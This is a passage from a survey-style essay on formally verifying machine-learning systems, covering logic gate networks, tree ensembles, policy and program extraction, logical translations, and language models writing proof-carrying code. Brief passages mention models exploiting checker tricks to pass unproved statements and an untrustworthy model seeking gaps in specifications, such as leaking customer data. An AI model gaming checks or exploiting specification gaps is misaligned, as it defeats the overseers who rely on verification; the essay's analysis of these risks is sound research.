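Logic gate networks are the most natural candidates for a SAT solver because they are already logic circuits. The proof concerns the hardened circuit, not the mixture of gates used in training. Every gate becomes at most four clauses. For example, c = a XOR b becomes

- a or b or (not c)
- (not a) or (not b) or (not c)
- a or (not b) or c
- (not a) or b or c

The first two clauses rule out c = 1 when a and b are equal, and the last two rule out c = 0 when they differ.

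*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this translation to check a property that covers all possible inputs. The networks classify people from tables of data, for example by whether they earn a high income. The property is fairness, meaning that two people who differ only in gender, or only in ethnicity, must get the same classification. Because the property compares two people, the formula contains two copies of the network, one for each person, and the solver looks for a pair that gets different results. If no such pair exists, the property holds for every person the table could describe.

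The last layer of each network has a group of gates for each class, and the network predicts the class whose gates output the most ones. To compare the totals, the formula also includes a circuit that sorts each group's bits. For example, sorting turns 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and the third sorted bit is 1 exactly when at least three of the gates output 1.

The guarantee applies only when the network's confidence is high enough for at least one of the two people. Confidence is the winning class's share of all the gates that output 1. If 90 gates output 1 for one class and 60 for the other, the confidence is 0.6. The solver repeats the query with different confidence thresholds to find the lowest at which the network is fair.

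Kresse and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five data sets, with five training runs for each size, and gave the solver eight hours per search. The solver finished for every network on four of the data sets. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 examples but twice as many features as most of the others, it generally failed above 100 gates per layer. When checking fairness between genders on that data set, it succeeded for only one network with 150 gates per layer.

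Verification time depended mostly on the size of the last layer. Adding gates to that layer while the others stayed at 150 gates made verification much slower, whereas enlarging the others while the last stayed at 150 had only a small effect. The slow part therefore seems to be counting the votes rather than following the logic. However, enlarging the last layer also helped accuracy more, giving 83.4% on income data against 82.6% for enlarging the others.

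They also verified robustness, which requires similar people to get the same classification even if their numerical features differ slightly. On the income data, the guarantees were empty when each numerical feature could move by four or five steps of its scale, because no possible person reached the confidence level at which the property held.

It is hard to say how much easier these networks are to verify than ordinary ones. Earlier work by Biswas and Rajan on ordinary networks of similar accuracy reported only counterexamples and timeouts, and no proofs of fairness. But their version of the property had no confidence threshold, so it was stricter and may have been false for those networks. Kresse and colleagues left out a comparison with another earlier method for ordinary networks because they couldn't reproduce its published times.

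Their largest networks have 900 gates. As of late 2026 there seem to be no published proofs about larger logic gate networks, although Benamira and colleagues have verified local robustness for a related kind of circuit. The digit classifier mentioned earlier, with about 10^462,382 possible choices of gates, has 384,000 gates, more than 400 times as many as the largest of these networks. Nobody knows how a SAT solver would perform on a circuit of that size, but the failures on German Credit at 450 gates are discouraging.

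### One decision tree

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold. For example, a tree can compute a version of XOR for inputs x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 by testing whether x1 is at most 0.5 and then, in either case, whether x2 is at most 0.5. Each of the tree's four leaves, the end points that assign a class, covers a rectangle of inputs.

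To verify the tree near an input, a computer can go through the leaves and work out how far the input would have to move to reach each one. For the input (0.8, 0.3), which the tree puts in class 1, the result is:

| Leaf | Class | Change needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5 | 0 | x1 falls by 0.3 |
| x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 > 0.5 | 1 | x1 falls by 0.3 and x2 rises by just over 0.2 |
| x1 > 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5 | 1 | None |
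| x1 > 0.5 and x2 > 0.5 | 0 | x2 rises by just over 0.2 |

If each input can change by at most 0.2, neither leaf of class 0 is within reach, so the classification can't change. If the limit is 0.21, (0.8, 0.51) is a counterexample. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of this method that runs in time proportional to the number of nodes in the tree.

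The method is exact even though there are infinitely many real-valued inputs. The tree is easy to verify because it has few regions. A tree with 1,000 leaves divides the inputs into 1,000 boxes, which a computer can check one by one, whereas a ReLU network with 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns.

### Many trees that vote

A single tree often isn't accurate enough, so people usually train many and combine their predictions. Kantchelian and colleagues proved in 2016 that this makes verification NP-complete. Each input reaches one leaf in every tree, so with 100 trees of ten leaves each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves to consider.

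An ensemble of trees can encode a 3-SAT formula. Each clause becomes a small tree that treats an input above 0.5 as true and votes "yes" if the clause is satisfied. For a formula with m clauses, the ensemble also includes m − 1 trees that always vote "no". A majority of the 2m − 1 trees then votes "yes" only if every clause is satisfied, so some input makes the ensemble answer "yes" exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Unlike the ReLU version, this construction needs no test to exclude fractional inputs.

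Calzavara and colleagues give an example of how trees interfere with each other. Three trees compare the same feature with 10, 12 and 17. The feature's value is 11, and an attacker can change it by up to 2. Lowering it to 10 makes the first tree vote wrongly, and raising it above 12 does the same to the second. But the attacker can't do both, so at least two of the three trees are always right. Looking at each tree separately would wrongly suggest that an attack can succeed.

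They avoid this problem by restricting the trees. In what they call a large-spread ensemble, thresholds for the same feature in different trees must differ by more than twice the attacker's limit. In the example, they must differ by more than 4, which is true of 12 and 17 but not of 10 and 12. The attacker can then use each feature against at most one tree, so attacks on different trees never interfere with each other.

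Verification now takes three steps:

1. Find the smallest change that makes each tree vote wrongly.
2. Sort the trees by the size of that change.
3. Combine the smallest changes until a majority of the trees is wrong, and compare the result with the attacker's limit.

Suppose two of three trees can be fooled, by changes of 0.5 and 1.2 respectively, and the attacker's changes can total at most 1.5. Fooling both trees takes 1.7, so the classification is safe. The running time is nearly proportional to the total number of nodes.

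Some of the difficulty moves from verification to training. Calzavara and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a trained group contains a large-spread subset of a given size. In the ordinary groups of trees they trained, no two trees satisfied the large-spread condition, apparently because the trees kept using the same thresholds for the most important features. Their training method picks trees that conflict as little as possible, then pushes the remaining thresholds apart by random amounts. This can fail, especially for large groups, so they divide the features into sets and train some of the trees on each set, because trees that use different features can't conflict.

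Verifying the resulting groups of trees took seconds on four data sets with two classes each. These groups were more robust than ordinary ones but somewhat less accurate on unchanged inputs, a loss the researchers considered acceptable. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosted trees, which add up scores instead of voting and are among the most accurate models for tables of data. It reports state-of-the-art accuracy with efficient verification, and confirms that ordinary groups become impractical to verify as they grow.

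### Discreteness compared with structure

These models were easy to verify because their restrictions limit how many combinations of cases a verifier has to consider. A single tree has few regions, trees in a large-spread ensemble don't interact, and a verifier can quickly determine the outputs of binarised units with few connections and low thresholds. None of these restrictions requires the model to be discrete. ReLU networks also become easier to verify when they have few inputs, few unstable units or many zero weights, and Xiao and colleagues had used this to train the networks in Jia and Rinard's comparison.

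An experiment that isolated the effect of discreteness would compare a discrete and a continuous model with the same size, connections and accuracy, using the best available verifier for each. None of the studies here does that. Jia and Rinard come closest, but their quickly verified networks differed from the ReLU networks in the zero weights, thresholds, input levels and solver as well as in the binary values. When the zeros were unevenly spread, the binarised network was slower to verify than the ReLU network on MNIST but much faster on CIFAR-10.

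Discreteness by itself has two narrower benefits. Integer arithmetic removes the discrepancy between the formula and the running program, and a finite set of inputs makes every query decidable in principle, whatever the activation function, but neither makes a large model quick to verify.

Premise 4 is therefore true of particular discrete models, most clearly single trees and large-spread groups of trees, but not of discrete models in general. The models that are easier to verify are also limited. Tree methods work best on tables of data, not images or text, and the verified logic gate networks have fewer than a thousand gates. The binarised networks that were quick to verify classified less than half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly after robustness training. Making a model discrete while keeping it as large and densely connected as a modern neural network would remove the straight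 pieces and gradual changes that bounds depend on, and would still leave an enormous number of combinations to check.

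## Verified programs extracted from or written by neural networks

Engineers can use a network trained by gradient descent to find a solution, then run an ordinary program in its place because the program is easier to verify. Max Tegmark argues for this in *Provably Safe AI*. If a brilliant researcher invented a new way to fly a rocket to a space station, Tegmark says, people would ask for the method as code and verify the code rather than put the researcher on board to steer.

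Some researchers extract verified programs from trained networks, but this has worked only for small tasks. Others have a language model write a program together with a proof, or write only a proof about existing software, which has now worked for 123 open-source libraries. Neither approach has produced a verified program that can recognise a cat or hold a conversation.

### From a neural controller to a decision tree

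A single decision tree is easy to verify, but trees are hard to train for tasks such as playing a game, where each action affects what happens next. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore trained a neural network first and used it as a teacher. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Let the network play, and record each situation and the action the network chose.
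2. Train a tree to choose the same actions.
3. Let the tree play. Its mistakes lead to situations that the network might never have reached, so record these too, with the action the network would have chosen.
4. Retrain the tree on everything recorded so far, and repeat from step 3.
5. Keep the best of the trees.

VIPER gives more weight to situations where a mistake would matter more. It measures this by the gap between the network's estimates of future reward for the best and worst actions. While the ball is far away in the video game Pong, the possible moves might be worth 20 and 19.9. Just before the ball arrives, they might be worth 20 and 10, so that situation counts 100 times as much. A tree trained with this weighting needed 769 nodes to play Pong perfectly, compared with 7,967 without it.

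| Task | Size of tree | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 769 nodes | How far the inputs can move before the action changes | Computed for five situations, in under 3 seconds each |
| Simplified Pong | 31 nodes | The paddle never misses the ball | False at first, then proved after a repair, in under 5 seconds |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 nodes | The pole stays nearly upright for ten steps | Proved in 1.5 seconds, using a linear approximation of the physics |
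| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 nodes | None reported | Reward 4% below the network's |

In the first three rows, the trees scored as well as the networks. For comparison, Bastani and colleagues ran the verifier Reluplex on a network that plays Pong. It took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the five situations and timed out after an hour on the other. Verifiers for ReLU networks have improved greatly since 2018, so the difference would probably be smaller now.

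The proof for simplified Pong uses the invariant that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. At first the solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network didn't have this fault, so copying it into a tree had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues easily repaired the tree by adding one node at the top that chose a safer action in this situation, and the proof then succeeded. Making such a repair by editing a network's weights seems very difficult.

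We also can't expect extraction to add a property that the teacher lacks. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove stability for the pole, meaning that it settles upright instead of merely not falling. Neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, because the reward didn't require stability. They got a stable tree by replacing the neural teacher with a method from classical control theory.

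The Pong tree takes seven numbers as input, such as the ball's position and speed, which other software has computed from the image. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that more recent work on readable game controllers also assumes a neural network that finds the objects in the image. It adds that VIPER's larger trees are too deep for a person to follow. Some networks also cannot be approximated well by a tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that when a tree approximates the teacher network badly, the extracted controller performs badly.

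### Reading a program out of a network

VIPER copies what a network does without looking inside it. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, instead converted the internal workings of small networks into Python code. The networks read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers in memory, called the hidden state. For a network that adds binary numbers, the method goes like this:

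1. Search for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify its weights in ways that don't change the outputs, and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Record the hidden state over many examples. Here the states form four tight clusters, which can stand for the four combinations of two bits.
4. List how the two bits change for every possible input, and search for the shortest formulas that fit the list.

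The resulting program adds binary numbers by the method taught at school. One of its two bits is the carry, k. If the next digits of the two numbers are c and d, the next output digit is k XOR c XOR d, and the new carry is 1 when k + c + d is more than 1.

Once the carry has a name, a loop invariant is easy to state. After n digits, the number output so far plus k·2ⁿ, where k is the carry, equals the sum of the parts of the two inputs read so far. Michaud and colleagues proved that the program adds all binary numbers correctly, not just those in the test set. They did this part by hand in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

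When a task needs whole numbers instead of bits, the hidden states lie on a grid. Suppose a single hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are multiples of 1.5, so each value can be written as 0.2 + 1.5n, where n is 1, 2, 4 or 5, and the program can use n in its place.

The method recovered correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. These included XOR and the absolute difference between successive numbers, the two functions that the absolute-difference network computes. The table shows some of the method's limits.

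| Kind of task | Recovered | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two strings of digits | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
| Running total, keeping the remainder after division | By 3 | By 4 to 8 |
| Whether the latest bits contain an odd number of ones | Last 2 or 3 bits | Last 4 bits |
| Largest, smallest or most common number so far | None | All five tasks |
| Simple physics | No force, gravity, a spring | A magnetic field |

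Michaud and colleagues kept only the tasks on which training reached 100% accuracy. So in all 30 failures, gradient descent had produced a network that solved the task, but the extraction method couldn't turn it into a program.

One cause was noise. For the difference between two absolute values, the hidden states were almost on a grid, but a few entries in the list were wrong, so no exact formula fitted. Another was that some networks used continuous quantities instead of discrete states to find the most common number, and the method can't turn those quantities into a finite list.

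The method also scales poorly. For bits, it tries every way of matching clusters to bit strings, and the number of ways grows from 24 for two bits to about 21 trillion for four. The networks tested were tiny, and none needed more than 81 numbers in its hidden state.

### Exact translations into logic

A translation that preserved the network's function exactly would avoid new faults like the one in Pong. Preto and Finger (2026), in *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks*, translate ReLU networks into Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1:

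NOT x = 1 − x

x OR y = min(1, x + y)

x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1)

If x and y are 0 or 1, these are the ordinary logical operations. For values in between, "x1 AND NOT x2" equals max(0, x1 − x2), which is the first unit of the absolute-difference network. On inputs from 0 to 1, the whole network is therefore

(x1 AND NOT x2) OR (x2 AND NOT x1)

This is also the usual definition of XOR. For the inputs 0.8 and 0.3, the two brackets are 0.5 and 0, so the formula gives 0.5, as the network does.

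Trained weights make the formulas longer because the weights are rarely whole numbers, and Łukasiewicz formulas alone can express only whole-number weights. Preto and Finger express other weights by adding side conditions. To express x/3, for example, they add a variable z and require that "z OR z OR z" equals x and that z is at most 1/3. Without the second condition, z could be anything from 1/3 to 1 when x is 1.

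Earlier translations could be exponentially large. One listed the network's linear pieces by going through its activation patterns. Another replaced each ReLU with several units whose outputs stay between 0 and 1, and a ReLU with a maximum output of 1,000 needed 1,001 of them. Preto and Finger instead divide each ReLU's output by its maximum and multiply the next layer's weights by the same number. This keeps the number of units the same, and the formulas grow only polynomially. Translating random networks of 500 units took less than five seconds on average.

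But the formulas are as hard to reason about as the networks. Deciding whether a Łukasiewicz formula can be true is NP-complete, and deciding whether it is always true is coNP-complete. Unless P equals NP, no fast, exact translation can turn every ReLU network into something easy to verify, because translating a network and then verifying the result would be a fast, exact way to verify any ReLU network.

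VIPER and the method of Michaud and colleagues don't contradict this, because they replace the network with a simpler program. They work only when the task has a small solution, and even then the program may behave differently from the network.

An exact translation into a formula could still be useful. People have already used such formulas to verify reachability and robustness for some networks, and Preto and Finger expect shorter formulas to extend this to larger ones. Their experiments timed only the translation, not any proofs. They also acknowledge that people may not be able to interpret a large formula.

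### Code that comes with a proof

In generation, the program is written by a neural network, not extracted from its weights. A person writes a specification, a language model writes a program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a proof checker checks every step. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, call this vericoding, in contrast to vibe coding, where a model writes code from a description in ordinary language.

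The language model can be as large and incomprehensible as any other. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. People have to trust only the checker, the specification, and the mathematical description of how the program runs. Tegmark says a checker can be written in 300 lines of Python.

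One task in the benchmark is to add two binary numbers, as in the extraction example. The specification defines which number a string of bits represents and requires the output to represent the sum of the inputs. It doesn't mention carrying, so the model has to come up with a method and prove that it works.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
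| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Tegmark's talk gives the figures in the last column, rounded to 82%, 44% and 27%, but no single model did that well. Models had five attempts at most tasks. Dafny was easiest, probably because an automatic solver fills in much of the proof. In Rust, a model must also handle details such as sums too large for the computer's number format. Lean requires more of the proof to be explicit, and the models had seen it mostly in pure mathematics. On 62 tasks about arithmetic with large numbers, including the addition task, the combined scores were only 48% in Dafny, 5% in Rust and 13% in Lean.

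The models did better when they only had to prove existing Dafny code correct. Tegmark describes a rise from 68% to 96% in a year, but the 68% is one model's result and the 96% combines the results of several. The best single model reached 89%.

A program can also be proved to meet a specification that doesn't match what people intended. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful programs and found this problem in roughly a quarter of them. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. They also had to block tricks such as a command that makes the checker accept a statement without proof.

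These scores are from September 2025, and current models would almost certainly score far higher. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Lean was the language in which models had done worst a year earlier. The proof is about mathematics rather than software, but the same kind of checker verifies both.

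The benchmark's tasks are also small; most need fewer than 100 lines of code. Research has since moved towards larger programs. For example, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding benchmark alongside Dalek Bench, which tests whether a model can complete and repair Lean proofs within an existing codebase.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

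Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest project of this kind so far, in which Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. People had already written the libraries, so Claude mostly supplied proofs, but it also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years and sometimes patched the code before proving the properties.

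The libraries come from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, as Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, explains. Fuzzing means running software on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. It uses small test programs that pass each input to a library. Claude's proofs cover 239 of these test programs, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property. For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without

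- a crash,
- a memory-safety error, such as reading past the end of a list, or
- a failed assertion, which is a check that a programmer wrote into the code.

There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so fuzzing could not try them all. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the proofs are about the compiled code. But the proofs assume a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor and cover only sequential programs.

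A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86, a type of processor that is much more common and harder to model. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind.

None of the 239 proofs shows that a library gives the right answers. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash, so it could pass. The proofs also don't cover parts of a library that the test programs don't use.

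The scale of the new proofs is still remarkable. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years, though that proof covers much more than the absence of crashes. Smith puts the new proofs at 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes of a billion. Nobody will read proofs that long, so trust in them depends on the checker, the model of the computer and the specification.

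"Doesn't crash" also means nearly the same thing for every library, so nobody had to write 123 detailed specifications, which probably made the project much easier. For most other properties, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) think that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easier to produce (*The proof is in the spec*). Keles is optimistic about formal verification but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

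The messaging app Signal, which Tegmark's group was already working to verify in late 2025, is a harder test. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) mentions it as one of several current efforts to verify a major application end to end. For a messaging app, people have to specify what it means for a conversation to be private, and ruling out crashes is only a small part of that.

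For software, this largely removes the trade-off in premise 5 between trainability and verifiability. Gradient descent trains the language model, but the proof only has to cover the code the model writes.

### The competitiveness objection

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds has two objections to using such software instead of generally capable AI. The first is that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. The second is that people should use ordinary software where it works better, but they will keep using neural networks for the rest, and somebody has to deal with the risks of those networks.

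Tegmark and Omohundro reply that a network's advantage lies in learning an algorithm, not in running it. The extraction experiments support this for some tasks. The extracted trees matched the networks at Pong and at balancing a pole, and came close on the half-cheetah. But the inputs in all these tasks were a few meaningful numbers.

Nobody knows a short program that recognises objects in photographs or answers open-ended questions as well as a neural network does. In a trivial sense, every network is already a program. The image classifier VGG-16, for example, can be written as a page or two of Python and a file of 138 million numbers. This form doesn't help with verification, because a proof relies on structure that the numbers don't provide.

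A partial solution is to use a network for perception and verify everything else, as in Pong, but the proof then holds only if the network outputs the ball's correct position.

Another approach is to check each answer instead of the system that produced it. For example, a neural network could plan a delivery route, and a small verified program could check that the route visits every address and stays within the driver's hours. Vericoding works the same way, since the checker tests each proof and not the model. This is a good solution whenever people can write the check, but nobody can write one for medical advice or the translation of a novel.

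Hatfield-Dodds also objects that AI restricted to being a tool won't stay that way. Someone will repeatedly ask the tool for the best next action, as robot commands, and run each answer. This makes the tool an agent, even if every part of its software meets its specification. A law such as Tegmark's proposed ban on unproven general AI could forbid this, but verifying the tool doesn't prevent it.

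The model that writes the code also remains a safety problem. A proof guarantees only the properties stated in the specification. If a payment system's specification covers balances but not network traffic, a program that also sends customers' data to a stranger could pass verification. Careful specifications can rule out many such cases, but a capable and untrustworthy model may well search for the ones they miss.

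### Tegmark's conjecture about extractable knowledge

In response to the limits of today's methods, Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent neural networks can turn a larger fraction of their knowledge into code. Cats can't code at all, and people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. Tegmark expects that a system close to superintelligence would be very good at analysing its own knowledge and exporting it as provably safe programs.

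More capable models produce far more verified material. In June 2024 the best model could prove about two-thirds of a set of small Dafny programs correct, and by autumn 2026 Claude had produced the proofs about Fermat's Last Theorem and the 123 libraries. But the conjecture is about a fraction, so it also depends on abilities that nobody can write as code, such as recognising sarcasm. Better models have more of those abilities too, and these results don't measure how many more.

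They also concern knowledge that was already explicit. Andrew Wiles had published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and the libraries existed before Claude verified them. Turning a written proof into one a computer can check takes great skill, but it differs from turning an ability hidden in a network's weights into a program. The evidence from extraction is more relevant and less encouraging. The trees grew from 3 nodes for the pole to 9,757 for the half-cheetah, and the methods of Michaud and colleagues failed on nearly half of a set of simple tasks. People built those methods, though, and the conjecture is about networks that analyse themselves.

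The comparison with cats is also less helpful than it looks. Unlike cats, people can write down how to add numbers or play chess, but they have had little success writing down how they recognise a face. Programs that recognise faces well came from training neural networks. Intelligence seems to have made some kinds of knowledge much easier to write down, but to have barely helped with others.

A direct test of the conjecture would give increasingly capable models a task such as classifying photographs. Each model would first do the task itself and then write a program for it, without using a neural network or any other large table of learned numbers. If the conjecture is right, the programs' accuracy should get closer to the models' as the models improve. Neither Tegmark's talk nor the vericoding benchmark includes such a test. The benchmark's tasks all start from a formal specification,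 and nobody has one for recognizing cats in photographs.
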